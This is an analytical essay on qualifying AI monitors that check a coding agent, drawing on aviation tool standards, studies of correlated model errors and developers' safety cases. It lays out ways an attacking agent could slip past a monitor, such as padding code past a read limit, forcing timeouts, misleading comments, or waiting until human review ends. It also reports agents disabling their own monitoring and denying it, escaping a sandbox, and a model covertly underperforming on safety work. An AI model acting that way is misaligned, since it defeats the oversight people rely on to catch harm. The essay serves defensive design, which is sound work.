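Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the public leaderboard Helm, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same answer.

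On Helm, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models with different makers and designs. One pair from two different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong.

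Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade the answers of others. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge that makes the same mistake as a model marks the wrong answer as correct. Judges underrated more accurate models, because a judge cannot give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. The company's monitor is weaker than the agent, so it may pass mistakes it shares with the agent and reject good work that it would have got wrong.

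*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports similar conclusions, using a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that. Nine judge models marked the written answers of 39 other models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, and the effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one judge rated a small model from its own family 71% correct and a larger model from another family 67%, although the small model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the larger one 51%.

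Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) reports a similar pattern in monitors. The verdicts of weak monitors had an average correlation of about 0.18, compared with 0.58 for competent monitors from different model families. Combining monitors also helped less as the individual monitors improved.

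Both 2025 studies tested models that are now old, and both mostly concern honest mistakes on exam questions. A model that deliberately adds a back door is not mistaken about what the code does, so a 60% agreement rate doesn't mean that the monitor would miss 60% of its attacks. Similarity is dangerous because the agent can use its own judgement to predict what the monitor will overlook. Using a different brand of monitor may not prevent this.

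### Protecting the monitor from the agent

FAQ D.7 also calls for protection between the two tools, so that the unqualified tool cannot interfere with the one checking it. According to Pothon, another of DO-330's FAQs suggests partitioning the tools in space and time, partitioning their functions, or deactivating functions. For the company, partitioning in space could mean running the monitor on servers that the agent cannot reach. Partitioning in time could mean reserving computing time for the monitor, so that a heavy workload from the agent cannot delay its verdicts. Deactivation could mean removing the agent's permission to edit the monitor's prompt, settings or logs.

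DO-330's objective to confirm that protection mechanisms work applies from TQL-1 to TQL-4, but not at TQL-5, the least demanding level. The main advice for TQL-5 is in the FAQ, which is explanatory and adds no guidance.

Experts from the Brazilian, European, American and Canadian aviation authorities worked from 2022 to 2025 on a common approach to errors that affect several supposedly independent parts of an aircraft. Their report, the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, says it is crucial that the error a monitor guards against cannot also affect the monitor or its response. At the company, the response includes the program that blocks a change, the alarm that reaches the engineers and the switch that stops the agent. Protecting the monitor's model achieves little if the agent can edit the program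 that acts on the model's verdicts.

This is a practical concern. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

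The cases do not establish that either agent wanted to cause harm, and the motive matters little for protection. An access rule enforced by an ordinary program does not depend on the agent's interpretation, as an instruction not to touch the monitoring does. The company should be especially careful if its coding agent also maintains the software that runs the monitor. Engineers should then read every change the agent makes to that software, even if they read none of its other changes.

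Protection is the DO-330 remedy that carries over best to an attacking model, because engineers can write precise access rules and test them. It still leaves one route of attack open, because the monitor has to read what the agent writes, and that text may mislead it.

### Two tools in place of one

If the engineers stop reading changes, the monitor needs TQL-4. Pothon describes a possible alternative for level A and B software, in which the user runs two dissimilar tools that perform the same check and qualifies each at TQL-5. This could suit commercial tools whose vendors will not release the development records that TQL-4 requires. An applicant would have to agree the lower level with the authority.

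At least one tool must still be qualified, even for the lightest uses. A tool that nobody has qualified and whose output nobody verifies provides no confidence that an authority can credit, and using several such tools doesn't change that. As Pothon puts it, "n x 0 = 0 for any n". Authorities have sometimes accepted two unqualified tools for simple jobs such as comparing two files, but those tools are so widely used that TQL-5 tests would be unlikely to find anything new, which isn't true of an AI monitor.

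If neither of the company's monitors can meet TQL-5 for detecting sabotage, then under Pothon's rule the company gets no credit for adding the second one, or for adding more that also fall short. The extra monitors may still catch more attacks, but the company could not use them to justify dropping the engineers' review.

ARP4754A, SAE's guidance on developing aircraft systems, allows a similar exchange. It sets development assurance levels for functions and equipment, using the same letters as software levels. When a catastrophe can happen only if several independent items fail, some of those items can have a lower level.

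| What needs assurance | One item alone | Two independent items |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion 2 tool, level A or B software (Pothon's proposal) | TQL-4 | TQL-5 and TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 tool (Pothon's proposal) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 and an unqualified tool |
| Aircraft function whose failure would be catastrophic (ARP4754A) | A | A and at least C, or B and B |

Pothon warns against applying the ARP4754A rule to tools. Two versions of flight software are both on the aircraft, where one can contain the other's failure, but two tools only affect how engineers build the software. If a code generator crashes, for instance, it produces no software and nobody is hurt. The warning applies less to monitors that block an agent's actions live, since they are part of the running service. Under the rule, a pair of live monitors could each have level B instead of level A, but that is a modest reduction, and level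 B is still far beyond what anyone can show for a language model.

Both exchanges depend on the items being independent. According to the Certification Management Team, two functions are independent only if their intended behaviour is sufficiently different, and writing the same requirement in another form does not count. Two language models with differently worded instructions to flag sabotage would fail this test, even if they came from different laboratories.

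The regulators also say that diversity should address a known susceptibility. Using two compilers, for example, protects against compiler errors but not against a mistake in the source code or the requirements. The regulators favour alternatives that behave more simply and use fewer sensors. If the company followed this advice, its second monitor might only trace where patient data can go, and read the code with all comments removed. It would miss most kinds of sabotage, but a misleading comment could not influence it.

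### Programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program from one specification, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority answer. Software engineers once hoped that separate development alone would make the versions' failures independent, so that two versions would seldom fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all the versions on one million random inputs and compared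 the results with those of a trusted program.

Of the 27 versions, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But as many as eight versions failed on the same input, and the researchers rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% confidence level. When they asked the programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

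Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several former students disputed the result. They argued that the programming had been casual and the testing inadequate, and that their own more disciplined experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their versions failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They also found no sign that the critics' main experiment had tested for independence. That experiment counted identical faults, but different faults can also make programs fail on the same input and so defeat a vote. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later analysed 20 programs written with a method close to the critics' own, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

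According to the reply, a single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and groups of three that voted failed on about 40. That is a large improvement, but if the versions had failed independently, the groups would have failed on fewer than two in a million.

Programs written by coding agents also fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to agents built on 23 models and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. On one million inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. In 158 pairs of versions from different agent systems, both versions failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the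 same inputs.

Much of the overlap came from one geometrical mistake. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. The agents made this mistake in all three languages, so changing the language offered little protection.

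Voting still helped. Groups of three failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single versions, but they would have averaged less than one failure if the versions had failed independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shortfall on a wider range of work, with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Groups of three achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when all the versions came from the same model.

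These experiments concern programs that people and models wrote, whereas a monitor judges code, but their lesson about evidence still applies. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs, because joint failures are too rare to observe. If each of the company's two monitors misses 1% of harmful changes, the company cannot claim that the pair misses one in 10,000 unless it has tested them together on tens of thousands of harmful changes.

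The company still has good reason to add a second monitor for accidental bugs, because it provides a partial benefit. It will probably have to investigate more false alarms, because either monitor can block a change. Against an attacking model, the average benefit matters less than whether the two monitors share a weak spot. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on this question. It found that monitors reading the same evidence tended to fail together under deliberate attack, and that adding a conventional rule engine helped.

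### Service history

Section 11.4 of DO-330 lets a user rely on a tool's service history, the record of its past use. Pothon explains how this could move a checker from TQL-5 to TQL-4. The user first qualifies the tool at TQL-5, claims credit only for what it checks directly, and keeps all the other checks. If the record shows over time that some of those other checks never find an error, the user can propose to drop them, using the original qualification and the service history as evidence for TQL-4.

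The company would like to do something similar. It could run the monitor alongside the engineers for a year, and if the engineers never found anything harmful that the monitor had passed, they could stop reading.

Regulators are cautious about such records even for ordinary equipment. The Certification Management Team accepts service history only as part of the justification for a remaining risk that the designer cannot practically remove. Its example is a widely used type of electronic component that sends data between aircraft systems. The applicant has to analyse how long the component has been in use, how similar the earlier uses were, what problems occurred and what has changed since. A company that replaces its agent every few months would have trouble accounting for the changes, because the record would mostly describe an agent it no longer uses.

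For accidental errors, a clean record can still be strong evidence. Suppose the company thinks its monitor is equally likely to miss 1% or 20% of the agent's harmful mistakes. The engineers read everything and catch 80% of what the monitor misses. During the year, the company learns of 20 harmful mistakes, all of which the monitor had flagged. The chance of this is about 85% if the monitor misses 1% and under 3% if it misses 20%. The first chance is about 33 times the second, so by Bayes' rule the company's even odds become about 33 to 1. It can now be 97% confident that its monitor misses only 1%.

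The calculation assumes that the engineers' 80% applies to the mistakes the monitor misses. If the engineers share the monitor's blind spots, or relax when they see that it has passed a change, a clean record is weaker evidence. They should therefore reach their own verdict before they see the monitor's.

Like the three-month trial described earlier, the same year may provide no evidence about how well the monitor catches deliberate harm. If none of the 20 mistakes was sabotage, the odds that the monitor is good at catching sabotage stay at one to one. Planting sabotage would give the company some evidence, within the limits of the 3/n bound.

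How strongly the clean year suggests that the agent is not an attacker depends on how an attacker would behave. Suppose the company initially puts the chance that the agent is an attacker at 10%, and a harmless agent would always have a clean record.

| How an attacking agent would behave | Chance of a clean year | Suspicion after a clean year |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks often, with a 20% chance of discovery each month | 7% | 0.8% |
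| Waits for rare opportunities, with a 2% chance of discovery each month | 78% | 8% |
| Behaves well until the engineers stop reading | 100% | 10% |

A clean record over a year nearly rules out an impulsive attacker, but it is almost no evidence against a patient one. An attacker that had already succeeded without anyone noticing would also leave a clean record.

The last row is a particular problem for section 11.4, because a clean record there allows the company to remove the later checks. If the agent's errors are accidental, removing the checks lets more errors through but does not cause the agent to make more. Removing them may, however, give an attacking agent the opportunity it was waiting for. The company wants to use a record made while engineers were reading the agent's work to predict how the agent will behave once they have stopped.

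The company could avoid a clear stopping point by having engineers read a random sample of the changes that the monitor passes, without the agent knowing which. If they read one change in ten and recognise 80% of the harmful ones they read, each harmful change that gets past the monitor has an 8% chance of discovery. Over 20 such changes, they have about an 81% chance of finding at least one, so the record still provides evidence about an agent that does harm in small steps. An agent that needs only one successful change would still escape discovery 92% of the time.

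## Would a higher qualification level solve the problem?

If TQL-5 gives too little assurance against an attacking model, requiring a stricter level would help mainly where careless development left the tool vulnerable. Unlike TQL-5, the stricter levels require evidence about the tool's internals, but most of that evidence concerns how carefully the developer built the tool.

### What the stricter levels add

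TQL-4 mainly adds a second set of requirements. The Tool Operational Requirements need to cover only the functions the user wants, but the developer's Tool Requirements have to describe every function and feature the tool has. Pothon explains that anything the user did not ask for then appears as a derived requirement, which cannot be traced to the user's needs. The developer has to check that these extra functions and features do not interfere with the functions the user relies on.

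A complete list of the monitor's functions could expose an important weakness. Suppose the company's monitor has a forgotten debugging option that passes any change with a certain word in its title. The user would never mention the option, but the list would include it, and a reviewer could remove it before the agent found it. The language model inside the monitor also has functions that nobody asked for, such as following instructions in the text it reads. A developer could list that one because it is well known, but nobody can list them all.

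The description of the tool's architecture could help too. It might show that the monitor reads only the first 2,000 lines of a change, in which case an agent could put harmful code after that point.

The levels above TQL-5 also add robustness tests, which check how the tool handles abnormal conditions and data. According to Pothon, to prevent wrong outputs, the developer either lists the ways the tool could fail and defines its response to each, or defines a general response and adds test cases for it. A robustness test would probably reveal whether the monitor passes a change whenever it runs out of time, which an agent could exploit by deliberately submitting changes that take too long to read. The test would be less likely to reveal that a reassuring comment can sway the monitor, because such a comment is normal input.

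At levels closer to TQL-1, the developer also writes low-level requirements and analyses structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have run. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) lists the coverage DO-178C requires for airborne software. Level D has no coverage requirement. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must make every decision in the code evaluate to both true and false. At level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's result by itself.

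Coverage analysis can uncover hidden code in a conventional checker. If one branch of the program passes any file with a particular name, tests based on the requirements will never run that branch, and the analysis will show the gap. But a language model performs almost the same arithmetic on every input, so a single test can run nearly all of its code. Its weaknesses are in its parameters, so coverage would look almost complete however many kinds of sabotage the model missed.

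The strictest levels also cover external components, such as the routines a tool uses to handle files or allocate memory. At TQL-1 and TQL-2, reviewers check that the developer has identified these components and their interfaces correctly. At TQL-1, tests must also exercise each external function that the tool uses. The monitor probably relies on a library that splits text into tokens before the model processes it. The TQL-1 tests might find a fault in that library, such as dropping certain characters. An attacker could exploit such a fault because the model would evaluate different code from the code that runs.

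These objectives reflect the qualities that DO-178C was written to secure. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), a comparison of certification schemes, identifies these qualities as safety, reliability and predictability. As proxies for them, evaluators check whether they can trace requirements to source code and whether the program uses resources deterministically. A program can do well on both and still be easy for an adversary to fool.

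The discipline required by a higher level does still remove some of the easiest ways past a monitor. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own document, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks that it had not noticed earlier. Routine checks on what a monitor covers could reveal such a gap much sooner, and an attacker needs no skill to exploit a gap in coverage. A higher level would therefore make the ordinary code around the company's model more trustworthy. It would provide little evidence about the model's judgement, which a capable attacker would have to target once the easier routes were closed.

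### Testing the monitor with another AI model

Engineers can write only a limited number of harmful changes by hand, so the company might have another AI model write thousands and record which ones the monitor lets through. *FTP1009 Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (Forum for Aeronautical Software, 2017) quotes in full section 4.4.e of DO-330, which covers tools that help build or check other tools. Under that rule, a tool that can only miss errors in another tool gets TQL-5, even if the developer drops other tests because of its results, since criterion 2 does not apply.

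DO-178B was more demanding than DO-330. Pothon recalls that its objectives for a development tool included the section on qualifying tools, so the same requirements applied again to the tools used to build it. Section 4.4.e of DO-330 limits this repetition. The Forum adds that the section applies only when the tool under development is at TQL-1 to TQL-4, so the tools used to qualify a TQL-5 tool don't have to be qualified.

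If the company decided that its monitor needed TQL-1, the AI model that tests the monitor would still need only TQL-5, even if the company had dismissed its human testers. If the monitor stayed at TQL-5, the testing model would need no qualification. The testing model would need the same level as the monitor only if the company also trained the monitor on the testing model's examples, because bad examples could introduce errors into the monitor.

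The result changes if the company treats the monitor as part of the live service, as the safety monitoring rule does. The testing model then checks the service's own software, so the usual three criteria apply. If the company dropped its human tests, the testing model for a level A monitor would be TQL-4 under criterion 2.

The lenient rule makes sense for accidental errors. Suppose the monitor has 20 equally common weak spots, and the testing model has a 90% chance of finding each one. The company repairs the ones the testing model finds, so the number of errors that escape through weak spots falls by about 90%. Suppose an attacking model also has a 90% chance of finding each weak spot, independent of the testing model's results. For each weak spot, there is a 9% chance that the testing model misses it and the attacking model finds it (10% × 90%). The chance that the attacking model finds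 at least one that the testing model missed is about 85% (1 − 0.91^20).

If the testing model found everything the attacker could find, the attacker would have nothing left to use. So a testing model should think like the agent and be at least as capable, whereas a monitor should be as different from the agent as possible. The best testing model may be the agent itself. OpenAI tests its containment systems in a similar way, by having teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from.

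A testing model that intends harm has a reason to withhold its best attacks, and GPT-6 Astra's covertly poor work on safety research shows that a model can withhold effort without intending harm. In either case, the test report would be clean. The company could guard against this by secretly adding known weaknesses to a copy of the monitor and checking whether the testing model reports them, but this check would miss weaknesses that only the testing model knew how to find. TQL-5 is too low for a testing model whose clean report would be the main reason to trust the last barrier.

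### Aviation's separate rules for deliberate attacks

Aviation deals with attackers mainly through separate documents. DO-326A and its European equivalent, ED-202A, set out a process for handling intentional unauthorised electronic interaction, such as someone hacking into an aircraft's systems. The methods for that process are in DO-356A and ED-203A, both from June 2018. EUROCAE's *ED-202B Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024) has replaced ED-202A. Papageorgiou (2026), in *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published*, announced answers to industry's questions about using the 2018 methods with the newer process. A 2020 EASA specification, CS-25.1319, made security a mandatory part of aircraft certification in Europe (Blecken, Hintze and God, 2024).

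According to a summary published by GlobalSpec, a standards seller, DO-356A covers only the aspects of information security that could compromise the aircraft's safety. It excludes physical attacks and the protection of business interests. The coding agent fits these documents awkwardly because the company has authorised it to change the code, which makes an attacking agent more like a dishonest employee than a hacker.

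The process begins with a risk assessment. According to DASA, Australia's defence aviation safety regulator, the applicant works out the aircraft's security environment, identifies the paths an attack could take, and assesses the consequences for safety. The applicant then takes account of existing protection and decides whether each combination of severity and difficulty of attack is acceptable. Software levels, by contrast, depend only on severity. Under this process, the company would assess how hard it is for the agent to get a given kind of harmful change past the monitor, which an average miss rate doesn't measure.

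According to LDRA's *Aerospace security framework*, a guide from a vendor of testing tools, DO-356A also introduces security assurance levels. The methods include refutation as well, which is an attempt to disprove the claim that the system is secure. Butcher (2021), in *Guidelines and Considerations Around ED-203A / DO-356A Security Refutation Objectives*, lists three objectives:

1. Analyse the system to find new vulnerabilities.
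2. Test how exposed the vulnerabilities are, and challenge earlier judgements about them.
3. Write a test plan, follow it, and explain any discrepancies in the results.

Refutation techniques include fuzzing, code analysis, formal proofs and penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the system. Butcher explains that tests based on requirements check that the system does what its written requirements say, so they are likely to miss unexpected sequences of events that lead to an insecure state. Refutation is used to look for those sequences. The goal is evidence that unwanted behaviour "has been precluded to an acceptable level of confidence".

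A robustness test of the monitor might check what happens when a change is too long. In a refutation test, a skilled person would try to get patient data out of the service by any available route, even one the requirements didn't mention. The result would be much closer to the evidence the company needs.

Refutation also has limits. Butcher's paper responds to an industry complaint that the standard gives no guidance on how much testing is enough, and it acknowledges that a poorly planned effort may miss vulnerabilities. ED-203A also warns that people may know about a defect for years before anyone recognises it as a vulnerability. The remedy is to use several techniques with different limitations and document those limitations in the security plan. The company would have to keep this document away from its agent, because a list of what the monitor misses would help an attacker.

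### Why the security standard still accepts TQL-5

ED-203A was written with intelligent attackers in mind, but its section on tools, which Butcher quotes, is surprisingly lenient. Applicants may still use the lighter level, TQL-5, for tools that can only fail to detect vulnerabilities, such as static code analysers. Tools and scripts that testers use only to carry out attacks need no security qualification.

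This is the best precedent for leaving the company's monitor at TQL-5. But in aviation the attacker usually arrives after the code is written. The programmers introduced the vulnerabilities by accident and did not choose ones the analyser would miss. The premise that misses are unrelated to the errors that arise can therefore still hold when the analyser runs, although an outsider may later search for the remaining vulnerabilities. An attacking model, by contrast, writes the code itself and can choose a vulnerability that the monitor is likely to miss.

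The analyser is also one of several layers, and a different component, the security measure, directly protects the aircraft from attackers. Butcher expects measures that protect a known vulnerability to be proportionate to the safety hazard that exploiting it would create. Because the monitor is the company's main barrier, it is closer to a security measure than to an analyser.

### Four possible rules

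The company, or whoever writes rules for its industry, could choose among four approaches. The table shows what each would require of a monitor that is the main barrier.

| Rule | Worst outcome as for level A | Worst outcome as for level D |
|---|---|---|
| Keep TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Apply criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Match the hazard | Software level A | Software level D |
| Add a criterion for deliberate attack | Extensive adversarial tests and a safety case | Fewer tests and a shorter safety case |

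The case for keeping TQL-5 is that heavy qualification deters people from using helpful tools. The Forum for Aeronautical Software reported that drone developers made this complaint about DO-330. The worry is more serious for AI monitors because better models appear so often. Suppose the agent makes 20 harmful mistakes a month, the current monitor misses 10% of them, and a new one would miss 5%. If qualifying the new monitor takes six months, the current monitor will miss six more mistakes in that time than the new one would have (120 × 5%). Monitoring also already takes a lot of computing power. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system adds about 20% to the compute used to run the models it monitors.

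This is a good argument for a monitor that supplements other checks, but it is much weaker when the monitor is the main barrier, because a light requirement then makes it easier for the company to remove the checks that justified the requirement.

Criterion 2 already exists and responds to the right event, the company's decision to stop other work. The company could also avoid the extra qualification work and keep the monitor at TQL-5 if its engineers kept reading. But criterion 2 changes nothing for level C and D software. For levels A and B, it adds the requirements and architecture evidence described above, which would close a few gaps but leave the model's blind spots untested.

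Setting the qualification level to match the hazard follows the same reasoning as the safety monitoring rule and commensurate security measures. DO-178C has 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D, so the effort would grow with the possible harm. A language model almost certainly couldn't meet level A. A supporter of this rule could count that as an advantage, because the company would then have to keep its engineers, put exact checks around the most dangerous actions, or take away the agent's permission to perform them.

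Level A mostly measures how disciplined the development was, so a monitor could in principle meet all 71 objectives without anyone having seriously tried to fool it. A strict rule might also lead companies to run no monitor at all, or to describe their main barrier as an optional extra.

A new criterion could cover any tool that people rely on to catch errors when whoever makes the errors may be trying to evade the tool. DO-330 leaves other industries free to define one. Qualifying a monitor would then require testing it against attacks by skilled people and capable models who know how it works, reporting results for each kind of harm, and testing again whenever the monitor or the agent changes. It would also require a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in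 a given context. The company's safety case would have to explain what happens when the monitor misses something, since testers will usually find attacks that work.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes one such test. A researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, played the role of a misbehaving model inside Anthropic and got past the company's monitors with modest effort. However, METR thought current models would find this very hard because their written reasoning is monitored too.

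This approach has the same unsolved problem as refutation, which is deciding when to stop. If the testers are less capable than the agent, their failure to beat the monitor is only limited evidence that the agent would fail too. A safety case can also be persuasive even when its evidence is weak. Even so, this is the only one of the four rules that requires direct evidence about attacks, and how much the company needs could depend on the hazard. TQL-5 evidence for the installed tool would still be a useful minimum because it would catch ordinary faults.

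### What AI developers do now

The leading developers have moved towards safety cases, under rules they set themselves. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each gain in capability brings new complexity. According to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026), by November OpenAI required every research workload in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case.

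OpenAI also describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent harm, limit it or alert staff. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which convinced the company that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. A model must pass a safety review before moving from research to staff use and from there to release.

Control Room, OpenAI's system for stopping research jobs, resembles aviation's practice of putting critical protection in a small, dependable component. It works in the inference layer, the shared software that generates the models' output. Raj reports that OpenAI put it there because research code is decentralised and changes too often to host critical protections, whereas the inference layer has fewer and more uniform paths. If Control Room fails, models stop producing output. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives the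 maximum delay between a decision to stop a job and the end of its output as 35 seconds. The stopping mechanism could plausibly meet a high software level because its task is exact, but the monitors that decide when to use it could not.

OpenAI tested those monitors by replaying the records of the Hugging Face incident through its expanded system, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is useful evidence that the monitors would catch a similar incident, but the recorded agents could not react to the new monitors, and the people who improved the system knew what had happened.

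Monitoring has a smaller role in Anthropic's case about misalignment, which its *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds from eight claims. The report rates severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed as "very unlikely". If a model did have it, the report rates catastrophic harm as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The confidence therefore comes mostly from evidence that the models are not attackers, and much less from the ability to stop one. An appendix describes the monitoring, including reviews of proposed code changes, and its limitations.

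Outside reviewers have checked parts of this argument with varying access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. Its reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. That review concerns the pace of research, so it is not evidence about how well Anthropic's monitors work, but it shows that informed outsiders can accept a safety case's conclusion and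 still dispute an important part of the case.

An aircraft manufacturer ordinarily needs the authority's approval for its security plan, including the refutation tests it intends to run, whereas AI developers choose their own reviewers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the arrangement for placing outside evaluators inside the companies is voluntary and lets the companies keep considerable control over what evaluators see and publish. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. That body could write a criterion for tools that face deliberate attack, but its founders would be among the companies that had to meet it.
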